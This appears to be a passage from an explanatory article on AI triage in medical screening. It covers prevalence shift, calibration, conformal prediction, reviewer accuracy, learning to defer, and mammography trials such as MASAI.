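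Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested how changes in prevalence affect classifiers on 30 medical image tasks. They compared balanced test sets with sets in which the most common category was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and cut-offs tuned on the balanced data were unsuitable for the imbalanced sets. Temperature scaling was not enough, because dividing the log-odds by a constant can't produce the shift that a new base rate requires. When they added such a shift and weighted the calibration cases by the expected prevalences, calibration error stayed close to zero, even with slightly wrong prevalences. This method reduced the average penalty for errors by 25% compared with no recalibration.

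The imbalance did not affect AUROC, so a developer who reports only AUROC would not notice the problem. Godau and colleagues also reviewed 53 publications that used the same data sets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. The most extreme imbalance they tested corresponds to a prevalence of about 9% in a two-category task, still well above the rates in most screening.

### A promised catch rate and a cost rule

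Even with correct probabilities, the clinic must still decide which cases to review. If a miss costs as much as 50 reviews, the cost rule sends a case to review when its risk exceeds 2.8%. This threshold is the same at any prevalence because it depends only on the costs and the reviewer's accuracy. A risk of 2.8% corresponds to a score of 0.17 when prevalence is 2%, but to a score of 1.33 when prevalence is 0.2%. At the lower prevalence, only about 107 of the 10,000 cases score above 1.33, including 7 of the 20 positive cases.

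The new cut is above the classifier's decision criterion, so the rule no longer sends every "yes" answer to a reviewer. It closes about 130 of the 237 "yes" answers as negative, two or three of which are actually positive. The table compares this rule with three other policies at a prevalence of 0.2%, with the same costs and reviewer as before.

| Policy | Cases reviewed | Positive cases reached, of 20 | Total cost |
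|---|---|---|---|
| Clear every case | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cost rule, corrected probabilities | 107 | 7 | 800 |
| Cost rule, uncorrected probabilities | 1,230 | 16 | 1,820 |
| Cut that reaches 90% of positives | 2,380 | 18 | 3,160 |

A clinic that kept using the uncorrected probabilities would have higher costs than one that reviewed nothing. Reviewing enough cases to include 90% of the positives would cost even more. Yet a public programme that clears 13 of 20 people with a serious disease may be impossible to defend, regardless of the calculated costs.

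The two policies conflict because a promise to catch 90% of positive cases lets the number of reviews per positive case rise without limit, while a cost rule fixes how many reviews a positive case is worth and lets the share caught fall. At a prevalence of 2%, a threshold that catches 90% of positives is optimal if a miss is as bad as about 120 reviews. At 0.2%, the same threshold is optimal only if a miss is as bad as about 1,220 reviews. An organisation that made both commitments at 2% will have to give one up at 0.2%, unless it decides that a miss is worse than it had assumed. For instance, the best threshold at 0.2% when a miss equals 500 reviews is almost the same as the best threshold at 2% when a miss equals 50.

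A rise in prevalence is more dangerous for patients. If 10% of cases are positive, a clinic that uses the uncorrected cut of 0.17 clears about 200 positive cases per 10,000. With corrected probabilities, it would clear about 46.

The correction also places greater demands on calibration, which matters most near the threshold. Flores and colleagues note that uncertainty about prevalence widens the range over which the probabilities must be accurate. In the running example, the threshold at a prevalence of 0.2% corresponds to an original probability of about 22%. A clinic that expects prevalences between 0.2% and 2% therefore needs accurate original probabilities from 2.8% to 22%.

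### When the patients differ as well

The odds correction fails if the new population has a different kind of patient. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most diseases range from barely present to advanced, and that tests make most of their mistakes near the boundary between having the disease and not having it. When doctors use a test developed on hospital patients to screen people in primary care, where disease is rarer and often milder, it typically detects a smaller share of positive cases and produces fewer false alarms among negative ones.

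In their hypothetical example, a family doctor considers a test for bacterial infection. A study that compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic reports 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Among the doctor's patients, 10% have a bacterial infection. Adjusting for that prevalence gives a 78% chance that a patient with a positive result is infected. A study in the general population, also with a prevalence of 10%, finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the chance to 50%. Both calculations adjusted correctly for prevalence, but the first used error rates measured in patients unlike the doctor's.

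Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, which found that prevalence was significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Prevalence and the mix of patients therefore often change together.

Suppose positive cases in the wider screening programme are at an earlier stage and score 0.5 lower on average. The cut that previously reached 90% of positive cases would then reach 78%, and no correction for prevalence would make up the difference. The classifier's d′ would fall to 1.5, so measuring it again could reveal the change, but only if the programme had enough positive cases with known diagnoses.

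### Conformal sets and triage actions

A hospital can avoid assumptions about how its patients differ by setting the threshold on a labelled sample of its own cases. Conformal prediction does this with a statistical guarantee. It gives each case a set of possible labels and chooses the threshold so that these sets contain the true label at a specified rate, such as 90%. The permitted error rate, here 10%, is called α. The guarantee holds for any classifier, provided that the labelled sample and the future cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same population.

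Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, use the standard construction. If p is the predicted probability of an event, the label "event" gets a score of 1 − p and the label "no event" a score of p, so a higher score means a less plausible label. The method takes the score of the true label for each of n calibration patients and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

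k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 31 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 29th-lowest score. A new patient's set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the set contains only "no event", the system releases the patient (clears the case). If it contains only "event", the system flags the patient for urgent review. If it contains both labels or neither, the system defers the patient to ordinary review. Li and colleagues count flagged patients as reviewed, because flags also take up clinicians' time.

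Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, earlier used a related method to sort head CT scans into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups. Their method guarantees a chosen share of correct answers in each of the low-risk and high-risk groups. For comparison, they tested a fixed rule designed by a neuroradiologist. Of the scans this rule labelled positive, 92% were actually positive in one collection and 70% in another from the same hospital.

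The conformal thresholds met their targets in the collection used for calibration, but in the other collection the low-risk group contained too many positive scans. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration labels, which probably missed some positive scans. Their type of guarantee, like an error budget, is weak for rare conditions.

### An audit with lung cancer patients

Li and colleagues examined how a conformal triage system performs when the predicted event becomes less common. They used models that predict whether a patient with non-small-cell lung cancer will die within 24 months. The training data came from 420 patients, of whom 59.8% died within that time. The new population had 123 patients with complete data and known outcomes, of whom 28 (22.8%) died.

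Li and colleagues randomly divided these 123 patients into three groups: 31 to correct the probabilities for the new prevalence, 31 to set the conformal thresholds, and 61 to count the patients the system released. They repeated the division 200 times. To correct the probabilities, they added the same constant to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the average predicted risk in the first group matched its actual death rate.

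They compared two ways of setting thresholds. The pooled method uses one threshold for both labels, based on all 31 calibration patients. The classwise method sets one threshold from the patients who died and another from those who survived. These are the average results for the model based on clinical data, with α = 0.1:

| Method | Patients reviewed | Event patients released | Death rate among released patients |
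|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, before correction | 100% | 0% | – |
| Pooled, after correction | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Classwise | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |

The correction eliminated more than half of the reviews, while the share of patients whose sets contained the true label fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system now released, without review, 39% of the patients who would die within two years. Releasing the same number of patients at random would have included 57.5% of these deaths, so the model's ranking reduced this share by only about a third.

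The overall coverage of 91% can't reveal this because most patients survive. Let π be the event rate and C the share of event patients whose set contains "event". Even if the sets of all the other patients contain the right label, overall coverage is at most π × C + (1 − π). If overall coverage is at least 1 − α, then

1 − α ≤ π × C + (1 − π)

and therefore

C ≥ 1 − α/π

With α = 0.1 and π = 0.228, the guaranteed coverage for event patients is only 56.1%, and the observed 61.0% is consistent with this. At a prevalence of 2%, the same α guarantees no coverage for event patients, because a system could leave "event" out of every set and still be right for 98% of all patients. To guarantee 90% coverage for event patients, the pooled method would need an α of 0.002 at a prevalence of 2%, and 0.0002 at a prevalence of 0.2%.

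The correction can affect the pooled threshold even though it preserves the order of the patients. Lowering every predicted risk makes the label "event" less plausible and "no event" more plausible, and the pooled threshold mixes scores for both labels. Classwise thresholds compare event scores only with other event scores, so the correction does not change their decisions.

The effect also depends on the model. For a second model, based on features of the scans, the correction changed almost nothing, and the pooled method released 41% of event patients both before and after it. A conformal method that assumes constant evidence within each class did much worse with this model, sending 8% of patients to review and releasing 84.5% of event patients. Flores and colleagues find that assumption unsuitable for outcomes that depend on time to an event, and death within two years is such an outcome.

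Li and colleagues present the audit as a demonstration of a mechanism, not as clinical validation. The data are retrospective and come from one group of patients, and the 200 divisions reuse the same 123 people. The researchers excluded 88 of the original 211 patients, 67 because data were missing and 21 because follow-up ended before 24 months. Each evaluation group contained only about 14 deaths, and the share of event patients released had a standard deviation of 21.5 percentage points across divisions. The exact figure of 39% may therefore not apply elsewhere, but the bound on event coverage doesn't depend on these data.

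### Too few positive labels

Classwise thresholds give event patients their own coverage guarantee, but calibrating them requires enough event patients. At α = 0.1, the minimum is nine event labels. With eight, the threshold would be the score at position 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, and there is no ninth score. The method then includes "event" in every patient's set, so it can't release anyone. Guaranteeing 95% coverage requires at least 19 event labels, and 99% requires at least 99.

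The calibration groups in the audit contained about seven deaths on average, and would contain eight or fewer in 77% of random divisions. With so few deaths, the system had too little information to release many patients, which explains much of the 95.6% review rate.

Using 61 calibration patients instead of 31 helped Li and colleagues only partly. The chance of having too few deaths fell to 1%, but the system still sent 85% of patients to review and released 6.6% of event patients. They attribute the limited improvement to the small number of events, but the model's weak discrimination is probably at least as important at this sample size. Its AUROC was 0.689. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, a system using a score with that AUROC would have to send about 82% of patients to review to release only 6.6% of event patients, even with a perfectly placed threshold.

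The shortage of labels is much worse when the condition is rarer. At a prevalence of 22.8%, a random sample of 55 calibration patients has at least a 90% chance of including nine events. For the same chance, the running example would need about 650 labelled cases at a prevalence of 2%, and about 6,500 at 0.2%. These cases would only make a classwise threshold possible. The clinic would need more positive cases to estimate the new prevalence and to check how many positives the finished system clears.

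## What reviewers add to the cases they receive

Deferring a case helps only if the reviewer gets it right, which is the argument's fifth premise. When one miss is weighted the same as 50 reviews, the cost rule sends 1,350 of the running example's 10,000 cases to reviewers, including 160 of the 200 positive ones. Reviewers who recognise 90% of the positives they see will find 144 of these, but reviewers who recognise 60% will find 96, fewer than the 100 that the classifier flagged on its own.

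The weaker reviewers still help, because they raise only about 60 false alarms, compared with the classifier's 223. But triage with these reviewers has a total cost of about 6,870, while a fully automatic classifier with the best single criterion has a total cost of about 5,970. At this deferral threshold, triage has the lower total cost only if reviewers recognise more than about 71% of the positive cases they receive.

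A hospital may know how accurate its staff are on ordinary cases. Their accuracy on deferred cases can be lower, for several reasons.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

The classifier may give a faint lesion a low score, and a radiologist may miss it too. Suppose reviewers recognise 95 of the 100 flagged positives in their queue but only 30 of the 60 unflagged positives. Their overall sensitivity is 78%, but they correct only 30 of the classifier's 100 misses. If they recognised 90% of both groups, they would correct 54 of the misses.

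Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, measured this overlap with ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. Sixty-six doctors took part, and about 14 of them assessed each exam. The doctors made more errors on cases where the AI was less certain, but their error rate rose less steeply than the AI's, so below some level of certainty they were more accurate than the AI.

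The best policy was therefore to send doctors some of the cases. As the share sent to them grew, the combined error rate first fell and then rose, because doctors began to receive cases the AI would have handled better. At the best threshold, every combination of AI and doctors outperformed both the AI alone and the doctors alone. On images from ultrasound devices that the AI had not seen in training, the F1 score was about 4% higher than for either alone, and doctors spent 75% less time. The share that gave the highest F1 score was 40% with one type of AI model and 5% with another.

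AUROC2 did not predict which model would work best with the doctors. Among seven models tested on familiar hospitals and devices, the one with the highest AUROC2 (0.80) had the lowest average F1 when doctors reviewed up to half of the cases, about 0.78. It was also the least accurate without doctors. The model with the lowest AUROC2 (0.73) tied for the highest average F1, which was only slightly better at about 0.79.

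Konuk and colleagues send doctors the cases in which the AI is least confident, meaning its probabilities are closest to even. The results at the best thresholds are probably too favourable, because the researchers used the test results to identify those thresholds. They warn that a threshold chosen on one hospital's data may not suit another's.

A clinic could measure its own reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases, but it would need many positives with known diagnoses. The running example has only 60 unflagged positives in the queue per 10,000 cases. If reviewers recognised 80% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

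### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

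Experts show the effect too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists by adding mammograms with known diagnoses to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where fewer than 1% of women had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images as a separate set, in which half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

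*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared past screening decisions on 758 mammograms with new readings of the same images. Half of the women were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists double read the set, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI's scores and image markings. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates using the equal-variance model.

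| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.21 |
| Half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.20 |

The radiologists did not know the proportion of cancers in the set. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed it was high and became readier to recall women without being aware of it. Their criterion did move a long way toward recall, but d′ also fell, which a change of criterion can't explain. The original radiologists were different people, and they could see earlier images and any symptoms the women had reported, which the study radiologists could not.

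Triage can protect reviewers from the low-prevalence effect because it removes mostly negative cases. In the running example with a miss cost of 50, it raises the share of positives from 2% to 12%. Reviewers should therefore miss a smaller share of positives than if they read everything, though they may raise more false alarms. With a miss cost of 500, the share of positives rises only to 4%, so the protection is weaker.

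The protection nearly disappears in the wider screening programme, where the cut that sends 90% of positives to reviewers gives them a queue of 2,380 cases, of which only 18, or less than 1%, are positive. If reviewers missed 30% of those 18, as the radiologists did in the clinic, they would find about 13 of the programme's 20 positive cases, and the catch rate would be about 63% instead of 90%.

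### Workload and the machine's answer

Long queues might also make reviewers less careful. In the German breast screening programme, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most without signs of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But the evidence that fatigue makes radiologists miss cancers is mixed. In a trial with about 1.2 million women in England, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested whether changing the reading order helped. In one group, the second radiologist read each batch in reverse order, so that the two readers would not be tired for the same images. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women in this group and 0.87% of those in the other.

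That trial covered ordinary batches, in which most images are easy. A deferral queue leaves out many of the easy ones, so its cases may take longer on average. If they take twice as long, 1,350 reviews need as much time as 2,700 ordinary readings. The cost of a review in the rule should then reflect the time that deferred cases take, which a clinic can't learn from its current average reading time.

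Reviewers may also rely too much on the classifier. This matters especially for misses, because reviewers who see the classifier's "no" and tend to accept it will confirm the errors that deferral should help them correct.

When the AI changed the radiologists' minds in the mammogram study, they almost always withdrew a flag rather than added one. One reader flagged 251 exams as suspicious without AI, then withdrew 102 of those flags after seeing its output, including 32 for women who had cancer. The same reader added only four flags, all for women with cancer. After the radiologists discussed the flagged exams, using AI led them to miss 39 cancers they had found without it and to find 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23.

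The AI also reduced recalls of healthy women from 124 to 53, so following it was often sensible. The developers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, and the radiologists moved towards its sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 96%. A clinic could show reviewers the classifier's answer only after they have recorded their own, so that their first judgement would be independent, although they could still revise it.

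Lee and colleagues note that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even if it is inaccurate. Low confidence might warn reviewers against following the classifier, but in triage, a classifier with a deferral threshold of 2.8% may be 97% confident in a "no" that it sends for review. A reviewer who sees that figure may find little reason to look closely.

### The best possible combination of two opinions

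In *Beyond Accuracy*, ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers calculate how much a person could gain from an AI's confidence. The person first forms an opinion, then sees the AI's answer and confidence, and chooses between the two. An ideally rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own.

Let h be the person's accuracy and a the AI's accuracy. Let d be the distance between the AI's average confidence in right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The model assumes that the log-odds of confidence follow a normal distribution for each kind of answer, with equal spread, so AUROC2 = Φ(d/√2). The accuracy of the final decisions is then

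combined accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

where

r = [ln(h/(1 − h)) − ln(a/(1 − a))] / d − d/2

The value r is the confidence at which the AI and the person are equally likely to be right. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers below that point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers below it. The person keeps their own opinion in all cases below r and is right in a proportion h of them. The last term adds the AI's right answers that the person accepts.

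If a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 66% of the time with an AUROC2 of 0.99, the formula gives an r of −1.79. The person overrides only 4% of the AI's right answers but 93% of its wrong ones, and the combined accuracy is 82%.

Li and Steyvers tested the prediction with 110 participants. Each watched 100 three-second animations of coloured dots and chose which of four colours was most common. Participants then saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AIs and could revise their choice. The last column below gives the formula's result with h set to 0.55, participants' average accuracy before seeing the AI's answer.

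| AI accuracy | AI's AUROC2 | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 0.66, more informative confidence raised final accuracy from 0.67 to 0.78. An AI with an accuracy of only 0.55 also led to a final accuracy of 0.78 when its AUROC2 was 0.99. Informative confidence can therefore make up for lower accuracy when a person makes the final choice.

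People did somewhat worse than the formula in three of the five groups. The formula assumes that the person knows how often the AI is right at each level of its confidence, that they always act on this knowledge, and that their own confidence is constant. Participants can sometimes tell when they are right, which may explain why two groups did slightly better than predicted. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a related analysis of image classification, finds that informative confidence from either the human or the AI can improve joint decisions.

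The conditions were much more favourable than in triage. Participants saw every animation, so they could catch an error even when the AI was confident. They learned the correct answer after each trial, whereas a radiologist may learn about a missed cancer years later or never. Every animation had a most common colour, so participants never had to look for a rare target.

The formula also assumes that the person is equally accurate on all cases. In the example with 82% combined accuracy, the person decides about 34% of cases. If these cases were also harder for the person, and the person's accuracy on them fell from 55% to 40%, the combined accuracy would be 77%. Li and Steyvers point out that the AI's metacognitive sensitivity makes no difference if the person is only guessing. The best policy is then to accept every answer the AI gives.

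### Learning to defer

Since the best route for a case depends on both the classifier and the reviewer, researchers have developed methods that compare the two case by case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced this approach, called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly*. They train the classifier to account for the decisions a person would make on deferred cases. The classifier may defer a case it could probably handle because the person is even better at it, or keep a difficult case because the person would do worse. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expected loss after deferral is the same for every case.

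Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train a single program for both tasks. The program has one output for each category and an extra output for "defer", and all its outputs are positive and sum to 1. For a case with true category y, the training loss is

loss = −log q(y) − [1 if the reviewer is right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

The first term rewards a high output for the true category, and the second rewards a high output for "defer" only on cases the reviewer gets right. With enough data and a flexible enough program, each category's output becomes proportional to the probability of that category, and the "defer" output becomes proportional to the probability that the reviewer is right. Choosing the largest output then sends a case to the reviewer exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the classifier.

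This version counts all errors equally, but the idea also applies to the cost rule if the reviewer's sensitivity can vary between cases. For example, two cases might each have a 5% risk of being positive, with a miss costing as much as 50 reviews. If the reviewer would recognise 90% of positives like the first case, reviewing it saves an expected 2.25 in misses and costs about 1.24 in time and false alarms, where 1 is the cost of a single review. If the reviewer would recognise only 40% of positives like the second, the saving is 1.00 and the review isn't worth its cost. The classifier gives both cases the same risk and confidence, so neither number can distinguish them.

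A case that fails this test isn't safe to clear. It may need a different reviewer or another kind of test, which a system with only two routes can't provide.

To learn such differences, developers need cases with both a correct diagnosis and a reviewer's answer. In the running example, a year of 10,000 cases would include only 200 positives for learning which kinds reviewers miss. The reviewers' answers may also change once triage begins, since reviewers will see a different mix of cases and perhaps the machine's output.

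The recent paper *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* makes such rules easier to adopt. It treats deferral as a separate step for an existing classifier, so a hospital wouldn't have to retrain the classifier. A learned rule still has to find cases where the reviewer is right and the classifier is wrong, and there may be few.

### When one model defers to another

Deferral policies are easy to compare when a second AI model takes the reviewer's place, because that model can answer every question. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested small, fast models that choose the next command in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. A larger model, Qwen3.6, could reason about the choice at length. Qwen3.6 alone had an accuracy of 0.69, measured as the share of 600 decisions that matched those of a rule-based player.

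| First model | Accuracy alone | AUROC2 | Accuracy with the least confident 30% deferred | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| doomGemma | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.03 |

Models with a higher AUROC2 generally gained more over random deferral. The rank correlation was 0.87 across nine models that had no training on the game, each tested with two orderings of the options. This supports using metacognitive measures to decide which cases to defer.

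But doomGemma would have done better without deferral. Its confidence was informative enough that deferring its least confident answers was better than deferring at random. However, doomGemma had been trained on this game, and Qwen3.6 was not accurate enough on the deferred decisions to improve on it. The AUROC2 of 0.86 could not reflect Qwen3.6's accuracy, because it measures only the first model.

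The result for the base version of Laya also needs some caution, because Bailo chose this model and the 30% rate using the same questions he used to measure the gain. When he chose them using half of the games and tested them on the other half, the gain over random deferral was still 0.13. But the gain over the better of the two models alone was 0.05, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.11, so the combination may not have been better than using Qwen3.6 for everything.

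The model's confidence was also informative in a limited way. It was high for fights and doors, which the model handled well, and low when the model should have collected an item or left the level. Among questions with the same correct type of action, confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC2 was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). Identifying difficult situations was still enough to make deferral useful here, because accuracy ranged from 0% in some situations to 98% in others.

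Results on medical texts are similar. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), Johann Emmanuel Li trained a small model to read clinical trial reports and decide whether a treatment had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. The model answered 92.7% of 1,218 questions correctly. A second model, Gemma 4 31B-it, which is larger but had no training on the task, answered 87.5% correctly.

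| Share deferred | By lowest confidence | At random | Perfect choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.4% | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 95.7% |

Deferring the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence gave eight more right answers than the small model alone, too few to show a real improvement. Deferring the 30% with the lowest confidence was worse than deferring a random 30%. The confidence scores themselves were good, since only 2.6% of the most confident 80% of answers were wrong.

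The reason was that the questions on which the small model was least confident were also hard for Gemma. The published figures imply that the small model was right on 74% of these 243 questions, while Gemma was right on 69% of them and on 92% of the rest. Someone who knew only Gemma's overall accuracy of 87.5% would have expected a large gain from deferring these questions to it.

A perfect deferral rule could have reached 95.7% accuracy, because Gemma was right on 37 questions that the small model got wrong. But a rule Li trained to choose which questions to defer did no better than deferring by confidence. Gemma was also wrong on 100 questions that the small model got right, so the rule had to find a few useful deferrals among many harmful ones. For a version of the small model trained on more data, deferring 10% of questions lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%. Li therefore released the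 version trained on less data, without deferral.

Deferral works better when the second model is clearly stronger on the uncertain cases. Bailo cites ReDAct (2026), in which a small language model passes about 15% of its decisions to a larger one and matches the larger model's results on two sets of simulated tasks. Human reviewers could resemble either the larger model in ReDAct or Gemma in the trial-report test, depending on the task, and the only way to find out is to check their answers on deferred cases.

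### Routing tested with clinicians' readings

Early studies of triage in breast screening combined an AI's scores with readings that radiologists had already made. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) simulated a system for the German programme in which the AI decided the exams it confidently classified as normal or suspicious. For the uncertain exams, the simulation used radiologists' recorded decisions.

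On data from two screening sites not used in training, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. With confidence-based routing, it could settle 63% of exams, and the combined system exceeded the radiologists' sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and their specificity by 1.0 point. The AI did well on the exams it kept despite its lower overall accuracy, as expected if its confidence is informative.

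Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, a system that learns whether to accept an AI's result or use the clinicians' decision. It uses past cases with an AI score, a clinical decision and a known diagnosis to estimate which of the two is more reliable at each score. CoDoC is therefore a simple form of learning to defer, because it routes cases by the clinicians' estimated advantage over the AI rather than by risk or confidence alone. On data from British breast screening, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems.

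*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a recent Norwegian study of 30,724 exams. In the study's triage approach, AI would read each exam first, and a radiologist would see only those with a high risk score. This could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

All three studies assume that radiologists would make the same decisions on the deferred exams as in ordinary screening. The mammogram experiments cast doubt on this, since readers respond both to the share of cancers among their cases and to the AI's output. The direction of the error isn't obvious, because a queue with more cancers may raise sensitivity while reliance on the AI may lower it.

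### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial avoids this assumption because its radiologists worked under the new arrangement. As Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...*, the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

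MASAI routed exams by risk. The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each level. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, so the exams most likely to show cancer got the most human attention. A system that routed by confidence would have given little human attention to exams with either very low or very high scores.

The AI also helped radiologists read the images. They could see its risk score from the start, and for exams with scores of 8 or more it could mark suspicious areas. They were told to read each case before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This limited their freedom to dismiss the exams the AI rated most suspicious.

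*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers found after a negative screen, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and others that were not yet visible. The table combines the two reports, and its numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

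| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The radiologists did not find more cases of the least aggressive form of early, non-invasive cancer.

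The difference in interval cancers is less certain. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count an increase of up to 20% as "not worse", and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening did not substantially increase interval cancers, but it doesn't show a reduction.

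Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and the known total was 420 with AI and 355 without. Random assignment should have made the underlying number of cancers about equal. Apart from chance, the extra cancers in the AI group are probably ones that in the other group would appear later or never cause symptoms. Finding them raises the AI group's measured sensitivity even if it doesn't prevent interval cancers within the follow-up period.

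MASAI provides good evidence that radiologists can work well with an AI that directs their attention. It can't separate the benefit of routing from that of the risk scores and image marks, because the AI-supported group received all three. It also doesn't test clearing exams without human review, since at least one radiologist read every exam. The trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, which also routed by risk, cleared low-risk exams without human review, so its interval cancers would be more direct evidence about the cancers that such a system wrongly clears.

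England began a larger trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026. It should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).
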